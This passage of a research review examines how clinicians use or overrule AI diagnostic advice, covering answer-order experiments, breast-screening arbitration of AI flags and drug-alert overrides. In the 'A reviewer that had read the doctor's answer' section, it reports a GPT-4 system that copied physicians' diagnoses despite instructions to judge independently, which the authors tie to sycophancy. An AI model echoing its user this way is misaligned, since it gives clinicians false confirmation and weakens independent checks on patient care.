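The objection seems largely right about the label, and it should make researchers slower to blame a special faith in machines. It is less reassuring about AI in clinics, where advice arrives differently. As Gaube and colleagues point out, physicians typically ask a colleague after they have reviewed the case themselves, and can then discuss the advice. A recommender can show its answer on every case before the physician has looked. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas many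 different colleagues are less likely to all make the same mistake.

### Who notices, and on which cases

Experience helped in the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, and it made an even larger difference in a recent one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 radiology residents were given 15 written breast-imaging cases created with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each with a supposed AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

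Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sensible and in 45.3% when it was wrong. On cancers, where the wrong estimate made the risk look too low, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of more advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed, from 90.7% with a sensible estimate to 89.3% with a wrong one.

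Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which practising physicians' diagnostic accuracy stayed steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong answer. Medical students deferred to the AI more.

Dratsch's very experienced radiologists got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong, likely in part because they could not check the advice as easily as the residents could. The residents worked from written reports that already described the findings, and someone who knows the rules can see that "3% risk" does not fit an irregular mass with spiky edges. The radiologists had to judge the image themselves, and the line between neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be fine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. That would also help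 explain the value of experience, since experts can quickly check advice that novices can hardly check at all.

The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues had a similar result. Wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where readers are known to miss things and a radiologist would most want help. A general reputation for expertise is a poor guide to who will cope. Among the radiologists, 28% correctly diagnosed both cases in which they received wrong advice, 28% got both wrong, and none of the measured personal characteristics predicted who would be misled. Since everyone received advice, some of those who got both wrong might have missed the diagnoses even without it.

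In the pathology experiment, more experienced people gave the AI less weight. Relying on it less can protect them from its errors, but they may also have discounted its good estimates and so benefited less when it was right.

Confidence is a less dependable sign. Pathology experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. It is unclear whether the confidence or the reliance came first, because agreeing with the AI may make people more confident. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of radiology residents, supports that possibility. When residents changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

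People can also sense that something is wrong and still follow the advice. The physicians in the X-ray experiment were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Early-stage residents in the breast-imaging experiment had some doubt about the AI's wrong estimates, but not enough to overrule them. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was sensible and 3 when it was wrong, while advanced residents' median confidence fell from 5 to 1.

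An explanation does not necessarily make advice easier to check. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students to answer exam questions with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The misleading explanations lowered accuracy, and the students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Correct explanations brought no significant improvement. According to EndoAI (2026), the misleading texts often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion, so a student could verify several statements and still be misled. The students had not begun their main clinical rotations, and those without explanations scored only 21%, about what guessing would yield on five-option questions, so they had little knowledge to check the explanations against.

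Even specialists may lack a clear standard for checking an AI's recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes a more lifelike test than a written case, in which intensive-care doctors examine a mannequin and a bedside nurse asks them to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) reports a physical simulation that recorded doctors' prescriptions before and after they saw an AI's recommendation, which was sometimes unsafe. The doctors changed the dose in 105 of 228 trials. But their first prescriptions had already varied widely for the same patient with the same information. When competent doctors differ that much, a bad recommendation can seem reasonable.

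## Does it matter who goes first?

In most of the planted-error experiments, professionals saw the AI's answer before they decided. If anchoring caused some of their mistakes, they should make fewer when they record their own answer first. Buçinca's online volunteers resisted wrong advice better with designs of this kind. Several teams have since given two groups the same cases and the same AI, changing little except whether the AI gave its answer first or reviewed the person's answer. Some results favour showing the AI's answer first, and others show no difference in accuracy. The largest difference contradicted the researchers' prediction.

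### Radiologists who kept their first answers

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read X-rays of 40 dogs. For each dog, they had to say which of 33 findings were present. The AI averaged the predictions of eight neural networks. It gave every finding a confidence score and put a red flag on those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight gave provisional answers first and could change them after seeing the AI's output.

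Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw its output from the start and on 89% when they answered before seeing it. Both figures are high mainly because most dogs have few of the 33 findings. The AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who recorded nothing would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are more informative, and radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of these as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

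Findings close to the 60% threshold show how much the flag itself mattered, because the AI was almost equally confident about those just below and just above it. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above. For radiologists who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag had less influence on findings that would need immediate treatment. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%.

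The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers and revised about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. They said the AI had been useful for 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% among radiologists who saw its output from the start. They also seemed less troubled by disagreement. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would ask a colleague in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the other group. Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

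Accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first, and the AI alone was right on 94% of findings. The near-tie hides two opposite effects, which Fogliato and colleagues found on the findings that experts usually agree about:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 96% | 62% |
| Radiologist first | 94% | 66% |

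Both differences are small compared with their uncertainty, but they are what anchoring predicts. In terms of the accuracy formula, showing the AI first raised *c* and lowered *w*. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy when the AI is right and *l* the loss when it is wrong. The overall change from putting a model of accuracy *a* first is then

change in T = a·g − (1 − a)·l

If seeing the AI's answer first adds two points when the model is right and subtracts four when it is wrong, AI first is better overall only when the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. The same people, with the same tendency to anchor, could therefore do better with AI first at one hospital and worse at another with a weaker model.

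### A reviewer that had read the doctor's answer

Physicians changed their minds much more readily in the trial of a customised GPT-4 system mentioned earlier. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, gave 70 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases in December 2024 and January 2025. Twenty-seven pasted each case into the system and saw its suggested diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other 43 wrote their own answers first, pasted them in with the case, and then decided what to revise. The system could also produce a table comparing its reasoning with the physician's, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

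The 85% score given earlier came from the AI-first group, and the 82% came from the AI-second group. The 75% score without AI came from the AI-second group's first answers. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, but the AI-first group led by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of an answer that would most affect a patient. These parts were worth four marks per case, so the lead was about a third of a mark. The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers' test treated every case as a separate observation, although each physician had completed about four.

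With AI second, scores on those decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. One reason for the contrast with the veterinary radiologists may be how each group was shown the disagreement. The physicians read an argument about a handful of diagnoses and had to say whether they would revise their answers, whereas the radiologists saw red triangles scattered over 1,320 judgments and could move on without responding to any.

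The trial also found that when the AI went second, its supposedly independent analysis often repeated the physician's diagnoses. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's input, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group. When GPT-4 had the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. To estimate how often it would have arrived at them without help, the researchers compared the lists it made from the case alone with diagnoses that physicians in the other group had given for the same case. Those lists included all three in 3% of cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

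The AI's answer drifts towards the person's, which is anchoring in reverse. Everett and colleagues connect this to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Other researchers have traced sycophancy to training on human ratings. The drift weakens the main argument for having the person judge first, because the two readings are no longer independent. A physician who sees three of their own diagnoses on the AI's list may take them as confirmation, even though the model has partly copied them.

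The check was small and was done after the trial, and its cases involved only two patients. Copying also did less damage than it might have, because the model listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat the physician's three and still add two of its own. That may help explain why scores rose anyway. A fairly simple remedy, in principle, is for the software to run the model on the case alone and save its answer before giving it the physician's. This is harder to do with a tool such as AI Consult in Nairobi, which is designed to comment on what the clinician has written.

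### An AI that got steadily worse

Answering first is supposed to help most when the AI fails. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 participants between October 2023 and May 2024 in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. They listened to 40 heart recordings and classified each as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before listening, and half answered first and could then change their answer.

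The instructions described an AI that had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had written the verdicts themselves. They made nine of the first ten verdicts correct, then six, five and none in the next three blocks of ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with an on-screen waveform from a different recording, as a further hint that something was badly wrong.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's verdict scored 52%, while those who saw the verdict first scored 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become significantly less accurate over the experiment. But the AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every change to match the AI replaced a right answer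 with a wrong one. These participants made enough such changes to finish below their own unaided accuracy.

Most participants did not notice that the system was failing. When asked afterwards for general comments, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned a decline, three from each group. When asked specifically about changes in the system, 18 did. Participants had overridden more than half of the verdicts in the last block, so people can repeatedly reject wrong answers without concluding that the AI is failing.

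Self-doubt may explain why recording an answer first gave so little protection. Among participants who did so, confidence before seeing the AI's verdict had already fallen by the third block, although accuracy had not. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves instead of the AI. When people answer first and then repeatedly see a supposedly excellent system disagree, they seem to be getting regular feedback that they are bad at the task. Tiredness might also explain the early loss of confidence, but the mismatched waveforms cannot, because they appeared only in the last block. The self-doubt explanation is also hard to test with these data because participants who saw the AI first never gave an unaided answer for comparison.

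The result is weaker evidence against answering first than it appears from the two scores. With 24 people in each group and the paper's reported spread of scores, the 12.5-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 27 points, so answering first may not have made people worse. But if it offered strong protection against a failing AI, the people who answered first should have done better than the others.

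### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

The largest comparison of the two orders comes from the skin-disease experiments in which physicians handled wrong advice better than medical students did. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, recruited 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians in 2024. Each participant saw 12 photographs. The lay people judged whether moles were melanoma, and the physicians had the harder task of naming the disease. The AI suggestions came from image classifiers the researchers had trained, and some participants also read explanations written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could analyse images. The suggestions were right for ten of each lay person's 12 photographs and for about 79% of the physicians'.

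Participants who saw the AI's suggestion first answered with it in view, then reconsidered after it disappeared. The others answered alone, then again with the suggestion. Final accuracy was almost identical. Among lay people, it differed by half a point between the two orders, and the confidence interval excluded a difference of more than about three points either way. Among physicians, accuracy was two points higher with AI first, with a much wider interval.

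The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that showing AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, for both lay people and physicians. The evidence is the share of "deferential" participants, those who gave no right answer on any photograph that the AI got wrong. With AI first, this share was about eight percentage points higher among lay participants. Among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations, it was 19 points higher, or 12 after adjustment for their background. None of these differences was statistically significant. Each participant saw only two or three wrong suggestions, so one lucky guess could remove someone from the deferential group.

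The direction fits the result for the dog X-rays, and equal overall accuracy is what one would expect if seeing the AI's answer first helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. But the case for extra harm is still tentative. Columbia DBMI puts it more strongly in its account of the version that Nature Medicine published in August 2026, describing clinicians as "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, Zewe concludes that it might be better to make users state a hypothesis before the AI offers one. That is a sensible precaution, though the experiment did not show that it would make diagnoses more accurate.

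The physicians appeared to resist bad advice, but they had few right answers for it to change. Working alone, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. Dermatologists would be right more often on their own, so testing them would better show whether seeing the AI first does harm.

### What professionals do with a late correction

A professional who answers first can err when the AI disagrees by giving up a right answer or keeping a wrong one. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini measured both errors in *Calibrating Reliance*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They combined six simulations from 2021 to 2025 in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces or endoscopy images. All of them recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In most of the simulations, the researchers had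 set the AI to be right about 80% of the time.

When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their first answer 72% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer between four and six times as often as they gave it up, depending on which of the paper's two pooled estimates is used. But when the AI was right and they were wrong, they kept their mistake nearly twice as often as they corrected it. Their accuracy still improved, by two points according to the abstract and 3.5 according to the detailed results.

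Reluctance to change their answers seems to have limited how much doctors gained from the AI. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans switched to the AI's answer in only 13% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by about one point. Accuracy rose by more than nine points among seven orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays, who switched in 44% of disagreements. Two groups this small could differ for many reasons, including how much room they had to improve.

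Cabitza and colleagues summarise the behaviour with a score for "appropriate reliance", which averaged 28%. The other 72% can include correct decisions, because when a professional and the AI both gave the right answer, the case counted towards the score only if the professional became more confident. A radiologist who was already certain of the right answer, and stayed certain, would therefore lower the score.

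The simulations had no AI-first group, so they cannot show that answering first made the professionals stubborn. Those who rejected correct advice might also have rejected it if they had seen it from the start. The dog X-rays are better evidence that order matters, because radiologists who saw the flags from the start accepted more of them than those who saw them later.

### Why the results differ

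The table below shows how much higher final accuracy or score was for participants who saw the AI first. A negative number means those who answered first did better.

| Experiment | AI alone | Lead for AI first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues, dog X-rays | 94% | 1 point | not reported |
| Everett and colleagues, written cases | 87% | 3.0 points | −1.7 to 7.6 |
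| Xu and colleagues, lay people | 83% | −0.5 points | −2.6 to 1.7 |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | about 79% | 2.0 points | −5.0 to 9.1 |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 0% | 12.5 points | about −2 to 27 |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so chance may explain much of the disagreement. Everett and colleagues planned their trial around 225 cases, enough to detect a ten-point difference between the orders. Detecting a three-point difference would have required about 11 times as many cases, or some 2,500, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. The veterinary experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in how often radiologists agreed with the AI. Only the lay experiment was large enough to show that the two orders gave nearly the same accuracy, and its participants had no medical training.

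Given the AI's accuracy, the differences in the first four rows should be small. If the effects seen on the dog X-rays held everywhere, putting the AI first would add 1.6 points with a model that is right 94% of the time, add 0.8 points with one that is right 80% of the time, and subtract a point with one that is right half the time. Part of the heart-sound experiment is compatible with this. In the first three blocks, the AI was right on 20 of 30 recordings, which is about the break-even point, so the order should have made little difference. The two groups' averages over all 40 recordings were close, so participants who answered first had probably done only a little better in those blocks. The last block does not fit, since an AI that is always wrong should most harm the accuracy of people who see its answer first. Either the reversal was due to chance, or some other factor was affecting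 the results by then.

Loss of confidence may explain that block, but it cannot be a general result of answering first. The veterinary radiologists could also have doubted themselves, yet they changed almost nothing. They were specialists with a median of nine years' experience, doing their usual work. Nearly half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment had no professional experience, and on average participants rated their own skill at the task as middling. The same design probably makes confident experts keep their answers and unsure readers abandon theirs. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced physicians they could have missed one.

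Copying by the AI matters only where the AI can read the person's answer. The image classifiers could not, and the heart-sound verdicts were fixed in advance, so copying can't explain the results of those experiments. It could explain some of the AI-first group's 8.9-point lead in the GPT-4 trial, because a model that repeats a physician's diagnoses is less useful for correcting them. Separating this effect from the physician's own anchoring would require a third group, in which physicians answered first and the model never saw their answers.

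### When each order should help

Showing the AI's answer first makes most sense when the model is clearly more accurate than the people using it and someone has checked this recently on local cases. The main danger then is that people will reject right answers, and both the veterinary radiologists and the doctors in the six simulations rejected many that arrived late. An organisation could estimate the gain and the loss in a pilot and put them into the formula, but it should also consider how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose that being misled by the AI leads to unnecessary surgery, which the hospital considers five times as bad as missing a correction. With the gain and loss from the dog X-rays, the AI would then have to be 91% accurate, rather than 67%, for showing its answer first to break even.

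Having the person answer first suits work in which people often have information the model lacks, or in which nobody yet knows how well the model performs. For this to be worth the trouble, the model should produce its answer without access to the person's, and the person should have to respond to any disagreement, ideally with the reasons for it on the screen. If professionals still dismiss nearly every correction, the hospital can send the disagreements to arbitration.

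A record of first answers can also reveal that an AI is failing, even if every doctor still trusts it. Suppose doctors classify 75% of heart recordings correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. While the AI is right 90% of the time, their first answers will match its verdicts in 70% of cases. If its accuracy drops to 60%, the match rate falls to 55%, a drop that would be hard to attribute to chance over 100 recordings. Final answers given after seeing the AI's verdict are less useful for this, because people who follow a bad verdict keep the agreement rate up. A hospital that generally shows the AI's verdict first could still have doctors answer first on a random sample of cases to check whether the AI is still as accurate.

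## Why correct AI warnings are overruled

When AI reads mammograms independently in breast screening, an arbitration panel settles its disagreements with the radiologists. The radiologists in Dratsch's study accepted many wrong suggestions from AI, but these panels dismiss most of the cases that only the AI flagged. Some of those women turn out to have cancer, though it is still hard to establish whether the panels are making a mistake.

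### The ScreenTrustCAD flags

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system, Lunit's Insight MMG 1.1.6, each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. A flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, compared what happened to flags from different sources:

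| Flagged by | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 women (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 women (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman when the flag came from a radiologist as when it came from the AI, yet women recalled on the AI's flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. If the panel had required equally strong evidence from both sources, these cancer rates should have been closer. The gap suggests that it required stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged by the AI, which would be under-reliance. Dembrower and colleagues wrote that "differential reliance" on the two sources could hide some of AI's benefit.

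The panel also gave little weight to the AI's negative results. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and 39 out of 40 of them had no cancer.

None of this proves that the panel missed cancers, because the 22% describes the 86 women it recalled, not the 1,800 it did not recall. The table would look the same whether all 1,800 had only harmless calcium deposits or 18 of them had a cancer the panel should have caught. Only following up these women can show whether the panel missed cancers, and the researchers planned to count their interval cancers later. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers also acknowledged that the panel may have recalled fewer women because the AI had flagged signs that are less obvious to a radiologist, rather than because the panel mistrusted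 the software.

### What happened when panels recalled more

Two other programmes sent cases flagged only by AI to a panel. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Mia version 3, from Kheiron Medical Technologies, in Aberdeen between February and October 2023. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Transpara 1.7.3 in Germany between August 2023 and February 2024. The German figures below are the results of double reading plus AI minus those of double reading alone.

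| | AI-only flags | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22% of recalls) | 10 |
| Aberdeen | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 (20%) | 8 |
| Germany | 861 | 149 (17.3%) | 10 (6.7%) | 12 |

The German panel recalled AI-only flags at almost four times the rate of the Swedish panel, but found only slightly more cancers per flag. It recalled about 14 healthy women for each cancer, compared with between three and four in Sweden. This would be expected if panels recall the most suspicious cases first, making each further recall less likely to find cancer. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the flags dismissed in Sweden had the same 22% cancer rate as those recalled.

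The comparison does not rule out missed cancers. Per 1,000 women screened, the German panel found 0.65 cancers from AI-only flags and the Swedish panel 0.35, partly because the software in Germany flagged a larger share of women. The products, thresholds and populations also differed, and the counts of ten or twenty cancers are small. Extra detections also vary in value. Nine of the ten cancers in Germany were invasive tumours of a type that tends to grow slowly, and Lehnen and colleagues raised the possibility that some would never have caused harm.

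A comparison of review panels in Germany and Aberdeen counts against the idea that radiologists reject the AI's flags to defend their own first readings. The German panel included the two original readers, who had already cleared any mammogram that only the AI flagged. In Aberdeen, two or three senior readers from a pool of five reviewed the flags, with instructions to recall women even for subtle signs. The German panel recalled more women despite having more reason to defend the first readings, although the two panels differed in many other ways.

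The Aberdeen readers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the flags and recalled seven of those 848 women. Three of the seven had cancer. When the readers took longer than two minutes, they recalled five of 16 women. De Vries and colleagues interpreted the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI critically. That may be right, since a familiar harmless finding needs little time, but three-year follow-up of the 1,290 women who were not recalled was not yet available. The AI could also change readers' minds. Four of the 11 extra cancers had already been cleared once at arbitration without the AI's marks.

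### The cancers that arbitration lost

Researchers can get around the missing follow-up by using old mammograms from women whose later history is known. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) did this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, with 45,602 women from two London screening centres, most of them screened in 2016. The researchers, some of whom worked for Google, replaced the original second reader with version 1.2 of Google's mammography system. Then 22 screening readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the AI arm and from a comparison arm with two human readers.

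They followed each woman's records for 39 months, long enough to include cancers diagnosed between screenings and those found at the next three-yearly screening. The "before" columns below count a woman as flagged if either reader flagged her.

| | Human + AI, before | Human + AI, after | Two humans, before | Two humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |
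| Cancers found at the original screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Interval cancers | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Next-round cancers | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

Arbitration spared healthy women a recall, as programmes intend, but it also removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. Of the 371 cancers that were found after the original screening, the human and the AI together had flagged 124, and the arbiters upheld 31 of those flags. Two humans had flagged 51, and the arbiters upheld 21, so the AI arm's lead fell from 73 cancers to ten. The final results in the two arms were similar, and the AI arm needed an estimated 40% less reading time even though it sent more cases to arbitration.

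The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, or would be diagnosed with it within 39 months. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. For 84 of the women, the researchers could compare the AI's marks with the place where the cancer was:

- In 24, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- In 20, it had marked the cancer and at least one other place.
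- In four women with more than one cancer, it had marked one and missed another.
- In 36, it had marked the wrong place.

In those last 36 cases, a panel that looked inside the AI's box would have seen no cancer there, so dismissing the mark was reasonable even though the woman had cancer. The most likely examples of under-reliance are the other 48 cases, especially the 24 in which no stray mark distracted the arbiters.

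The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who had or would develop a cancer, but they also correctly overruled it on 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each of those cancers. If they had accepted every warning they turned down, they would have recalled another 2,400 women, of whom 3.9% had or would develop a cancer, compared with 20% of the women actually recalled in the AI arm. Further tests might not have found all 93 cancers, because the AI had often pointed to the wrong spot.

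### Why most warnings are false

These figures are largely due to how rare cancer is among the women being discussed. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (*High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2026) ran two models, Insight MMG 1.1.7.2 and a Norwegian research model, on about 130,000 Norwegian screening mammograms. Of the 5% of mammograms with the highest scores, nearly 90% showed no cancer.

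An AI-only flag is even weaker evidence, because two people have already read the mammogram and seen no reason to recall the woman. Suppose two radiologists clear 10,000 women, and 20 of them have a cancer that will surface later. An AI that flags eight of the 20, and 5% of the healthy women, produces 507 flags, of which only 1.6% are right. A panel that dismissed every flag would be correct more than 98% of the time and would miss all eight cancers the AI had flagged. Its members could go for weeks without seeing a warning they should have accepted, and their record would look excellent to them.

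By the same reasoning, we would expect people to accept a larger share of warnings from an alarm that goes off only when suspicion is strong. PRAIM's safety net was set that way, and Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists accepted about half of its alerts.

False alarms also tend to look alike. When Martiniussen and colleagues reviewed 120 high-scoring mammograms from women who stayed free of cancer, calcium deposits alone accounted for about 70% of the models' marks. In the London study, 12 of the 21 readers who answered a survey said the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits. A reader who has learned this will dismiss such marks quickly and usually be right. But deposits alone were also the visible sign in a quarter of the 120 cancers that the Norwegian team reviewed, so a reader with this habit may also dismiss correct warnings.

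### Findings no human can see

Some AI warnings are about mammograms on which radiologists find nothing, even when they know that cancer followed. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) found that 82 of 119 interval cancers in a Swiss programme showed no visible abnormality on the earlier mammogram. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, the share was 41% of 46 cancers. An AI model gave its highest risk score to 37% of all 46.

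A model may detect patterns too faint for people to see, or something elsewhere in the breast may have raised its score. Studies support both explanations. In a 2021 Swedish study led by Lång, summarised in *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, AI gave the top score to 143 of 429 interval cancers and marked the right place in 83 of those 143. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, which covers women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, ten interval cancers had an intermediate or elevated score. The tool marked the cancer in three and a different region in seven.

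Arbiters have no good way to act on a warning like this, because a recall usually means closer images or a biopsy of a particular place, and they can't see a place to examine. Asking them to trust the AI more would send many healthy women for tests with no clear target. Warren and colleagues mention other options, such as extra imaging or earlier follow-up for some women, and sending cases straight to recall when the AI is very confident. Extra imaging and earlier follow-up treat the score as an estimate of risk, so nobody has to agree that a tumour is visible. Programmes would need to test whether these two options find enough cancers to justify the additional scans.

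### Ignored drug alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer with software that warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions as they prescribe. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, not machine learning. This report classes them as reviewers because they appear after the doctor has chosen a drug. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for interaction alerts. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see many unimportant warnings stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the few alerts that could prevent harm.

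Some systems produce so many unimportant alerts that staff are right to override most of them. The same 2025 review describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later assessment found 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, so doctors with perfect judgment would have overridden that share. The centre withdrew the system and brought back a version with 75% fewer alerts. Alerts can also malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a reminder meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

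An override can also be a partial agreement with the alert. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020, of which doctors overrode 92%. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, about three in five overrides followed some of the alert's advice, but a reason picked to close a pop-up is weak evidence that anyone did the monitoring. Similarly, in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease 60% of the time, most often because they planned to repeat the measurement.

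Doctors can be less likely to override alerts based on facts about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings from 2020 to 2024 about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before and only 4% when the patient had not. They also overrode fewer when the genetic effect was stronger. They evidently weighed the warning against what they knew of the patient, though a patient who has tolerated a painkiller so far may still be harmed by it.

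To tell good overrides from bad ones, experts have to review individual cases and ask whether the alert's content was appropriate and whether it was relevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) assessed both at Erlangen University Hospital. An alert can be right that two drugs interact and still be useless to a doctor who is already checking for the interaction. Too many false alarms can't be the whole reason people ignore warnings, since clinicians in the Penda trial often failed to act fully on red warnings, even though nearly all of them were sound.

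### Should arbiters know which reader was the AI?

If panels reject correct flags because they come from a machine, hiding the source should lead them to reject fewer. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with Hera-MI's Breast-SlimView system. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, they could see the marks of a first reader, which was either the AI or another radiologist. All the marks looked the same, and the researchers randomly chose when to reveal their source.

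Telling radiologists that the first reader was the AI raised the share of readings in which they corrected one of its errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. They also dismissed 13 correct AI flags, seven when they knew the source and six when they did not, but dismissed no correct flags from radiologists.

Distrust of AI can't easily explain the six cases in which a radiologist dismissed a mark without being told that an AI had made it. The overlooked cancers were mostly small masses or subtle asymmetries, which suggests that the radiologists were unconvinced by what they saw in the marked areas. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out some effect of the label. The study also differed from ordinary arbitration, since one person reviewed another's marks without earlier mammograms, and cancer was far more common than in a clinic.

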